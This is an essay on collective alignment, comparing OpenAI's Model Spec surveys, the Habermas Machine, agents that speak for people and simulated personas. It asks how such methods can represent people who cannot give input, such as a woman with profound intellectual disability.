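OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants each read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, but not the Spec itself. OpenAI had chosen the requests because people might disagree about the best response. For each request, participants ranked four responses, gave their reasons, scored grading criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from OpenAI's earlier training of the model on data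 about human preferences, rather than from the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also focused on preferences the participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

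### Newer surveys and the people they miss

Two more recent studies suggest that a single set of preferences hides a great deal of disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers to PRISM, an earlier survey that asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, while others meant that it should follow experts or be willing to give unpopular views. Fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value.

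The answers averaged 40 words and were hard to interpret. Two people independently classified a sample of them by the values each answer mentioned, and they agreed only about halfway between chance and complete agreement (kappa = 0.49).

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, describes a study of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated five chatbot responses for five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers used the ratings to train seven small models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using only the majority's rating of each response. This is a good reason to keep minority ratings, but keeping them can only help minorities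 who submit ratings.

| Exercise | People | What they had to do | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Vote on statements in English or write new ones | An experimental model, and one principle in later models |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Read English, rank responses and explain the rankings | Some parts of the Model Spec |
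| PRISM question | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Write two to five sentences | Nothing directly; researchers analysed the answers |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people in the US and Germany | Read and rate responses in English or German | Seven experimental models |

All four exercises miss infants, people who have never had language, and people whose dementia is as advanced as Leonard's. They also miss many people who do have opinions, including those who cannot read well, have no internet access or do not know the languages used. Everyone who took part had volunteered, like the people who attend public meetings. Ali and colleagues balanced their sample by sex, age, ethnicity, politics and country, but not by disability, so it could have included very few disabled people.

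If he can type, Victor might do better online than in a meeting, because nobody would have to hear him. Dom would need someone to read the responses to him and interpret his signs. Ranking four responses can take five yes-or-no answers, so even the minimum of five requests in OpenAI's survey could take him 25 answers. The helper would know the responses and might steer him towards one without noticing.

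### People who give the model no instructions

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the Spec, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so it matters how a model treats people who give none.

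Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Ruth has none of these roles. If a support worker asks ChatGPT to draft the monthly plan, the worker is the user and Ruth is someone the plan affects.

The Spec gives some protection to people in her position. Its five values include minimising harm and acting with care, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The introduction to the previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), calls human safety and human rights "paramount". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that these fundamental limits have not changed.

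Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user's friend, Leo, has recently stopped drinking. When the user asks for a birthday invitation, the model suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning why there is no bar. Leo has given no instructions, but the model takes his interests into account, which it can do only because the user told it about him.

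Suppose the support worker asks for a plan that sends everyone to the cinema on Thursdays, because that takes only one driver. If the home's notes are in the conversation, the model could point out that Ruth would miss her swim. If the worker still wants the plan, the model will probably write it, since cancelling a swim is far from any fundamental limit. If the notes don't mention Ruth's swimming, the model can't raise the problem at all.

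The Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may predict how a user would feel after reflection and help the user to reflect, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. If she once said that predictable hours matter to her, the model may assume they still do, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it. This is much more cautious than CEV, under which an AI would act on its predictions of what people would want.

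A model that followed this rule would not treat a guess about Ruth as her consent. But Ruth could not correct the model's assumptions, so the support worker, who wants the one-driver plan, would have to do it.

Mowshowitz regrets that the new version drops a section telling the model to love humanity, which OpenAI classed as style guidance. He has a point, because general goodwill would matter most to people who cannot give instructions. But a model that acted on its own idea of what absent people need could become paternalistic, a risk noted in the Spec. Without the model's judgement, though, Ruth would depend on another person's, so the more useful safeguard is to let someone other than the worker check the plan.

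### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

The surveys collected opinions one person at a time. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024, is an AI system that helps a small group agree on a statement. It works in five steps:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
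3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. The members criticise the draft in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, 439 people worked in groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. Members' opinions also tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

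The voting rule does little to protect minorities. If three members of a group of five are predicted to rank the same draft first, that draft wins, however much the other two dislike it. A minority therefore has to rely on the drafting and the round of criticism. The researchers compared the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. That is better than ignoring dissenters, but a statement can mention an objection to closing the pool and still recommend closing it.

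The machine probably helps some people who write badly. The model combines clumsy and elegant sentences into a draft in its own prose, and nobody can interrupt or talk for longer than everyone else. But if someone writes only "pool good", the second model has little information for predicting how he would rank four drafts that all favour the pool. The results are averages, so they don't show how well the machine works for the least fluent writers.

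If Ruth were a member, the second model would have no opinion of hers from which to predict her ranking. At best, it could treat her as a typical participant, and she could not object to the resulting draft.

### Agents that speak for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that systems such as the Habermas Machine still need people to contribute each time. They tested AI agents that interview a person once and then take part in a discussion on that person's behalf. Each agent sends one message per round under an alias, which hides the signs of status that affect human discussions. A separate "Policy Writer" agent keeps revising a draft policy.

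The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group gives each priority 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 percentage points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity score of 80.

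People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those built on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference. So the retired accountant at the pool hearing might have no advantage over the mother if agents spoke for them both, unless he knew to tell his agent to write more and concede less.

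Anthis and colleagues then tested the method on 746 American adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant tried three processes:

- a direct discussion with four AI agents
- a discussion in which an agent represented the participant
- an interview with a single AI that wrote the policy alone

On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the results of a questionnaire about each process (0.26 out of 0.38 standard deviations). Agents closed about 58% of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and only 40% in ratings given during the discussions. On fairness, participants rated agents about as highly as direct discussion.

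The direct discussion was also with machines, so the study did not compare agents with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer agents or such a meeting. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could use such agents to manipulate policy.

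An agent could greatly help someone who can answer questions but dislikes arguing. Levine noted that privileged people can hire lawyers to give reasons for them, and a cheap agent would let many more people do something similar. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation and warn against replacing it. This sensible advice doesn't help Ruth, because an agent cannot interview her and she has no participation to amplify.

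Quality checks can also exclude people with milder impairments from research. Of the 814 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 68 for failing an attention check, a question meant to catch participants who aren't reading carefully. Such checks remove careless answers, but they can also remove people who are trying hard and find the instructions confusing.

### Simulated groups and the differences within them

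Instead of interviewing people, some researchers ask a language model to answer as, say, a seventy-year-old woman or a conservative voter. Models can often predict a group's common answers, but they tend to make its members too similar. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which the preferences of 21 models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Anthis and colleagues cite another in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as they debated.

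Anthis and colleagues' early tests also suggest that simulated people agree too easily. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, the agents reached agreement by the earliest possible round every time. The researchers switched the topic to budgets to create more conflict. They say they didn't intend their simulated people to forecast how real people would behave.

In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson published a study that tested this problem directly by comparing four language models with 3,200 people across 16 social identities. They found that the models understated differences within groups. The models also often answered more like outsiders imagining a group than like its members, probably because text online rarely identifies its author's background.

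A simulation can hide differences within a group even when each individual guess is reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 disabled swimmers like company in the pool and 40 prefer to swim alone, and a model knows nothing else about them. If it guesses "company" for everyone, it is right about 60 people, but the simulated group includes no one who prefers to swim alone. If it instead assigns "alone" to a random 40, the group has the right proportions, but the model is right about only 52 individuals on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). The first method is better for guessing one person's preference and the second for representing the group, but the council can't use either to learn which swimmers want to be alone.

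### Three kinds of stand-in

These systems can stand in for an absent person in three ways, which need different information.

An agent can learn from a person's own words. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, for example, her agent would get about 68% right. Such an agent could draw on Leonard's letters, as the patient preference predictors would, although it would represent his views at the time he wrote them. It cannot be built for Ruth. Someone could train a model on films of her to predict whether she will go willingly to the minibus, but that model would predict her behaviour rather than express her opinions.

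A model can also simulate a member of a group. If someone asks it to speak as a woman with a profound intellectual disability, it will produce fluent sentences unlike anything Ruth could say. Models can learn about most groups partly from what their members have written, but people who have never had language have written nothing. The model would have to rely on what parents, doctors, charities and philosophers have written about them. It may also have learned from messages produced through facilitated communication, and could therefore repeat a helper's words as if a disabled person had written them.

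*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that models might approach impartiality because they contain descriptions of many social identities without having any one of them. It adds that these descriptions have gaps, and that a model may contain descriptions of suffering without understanding what it is like to suffer. For Ruth's group, there are no first-person accounts at all. Researchers also could not repeat the comparison by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson for this group, because there are no answers from its members to compare with the model's.

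Finally, someone can instruct an AI to argue for an absent person as an advocate, without pretending to be her. This is still possible for Ruth. The AI could read every note the staff have made about her, attend every monthly meeting and object to losing the Thursday swim. It would not get tired, and it would have no preference of its own for the cinema.

| Stand-in | What it needs | Possible for Ruth? | Whose descriptions it repeats |
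| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent built from one person's words | Letters, interviews or other records | No | The person's own |
| Simulated member of a group | A label for the group | Yes, but only from outsiders' accounts | Those of people who wrote about the group |
| Advocate for an absent person | Information about her and instructions to argue for her | Yes | Those of the people who supplied the information |

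The advocate would still depend on what the staff had noticed. If they had mistaken Ruth's excitement for pleasure, it would repeat their mistake more persuasively than they could. If the notes didn't cover something, it might fall back on what people usually say about disability. The home could reduce this risk by requiring the advocate to identify the note behind each claim and to say when there isn't one. It could also run two advocates, one using the staff's notes and the other using her family's, and check where they disagree. A second advocate would cost little, but the comparison would detect only mistakes that the staff and the family didn't share.

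Someone also has to control the AI advocate. Anthis and colleagues refer to proposals for agents that would serve one individual, as a personal lawyer does. A client can normally correct or dismiss her lawyer, but Ruth could not correct or dismiss an AI advocate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the same weakness in predictive policing, where the communities most affected are least able to correct the system. If the manager of Ruth's home wrote the AI advocate's instructions, he could make it brief and cooperative, and agents with those settings had less influence in the budget experiment. An outside advocate or a relative should therefore control the instructions and be able to read what the AI said at the meeting.
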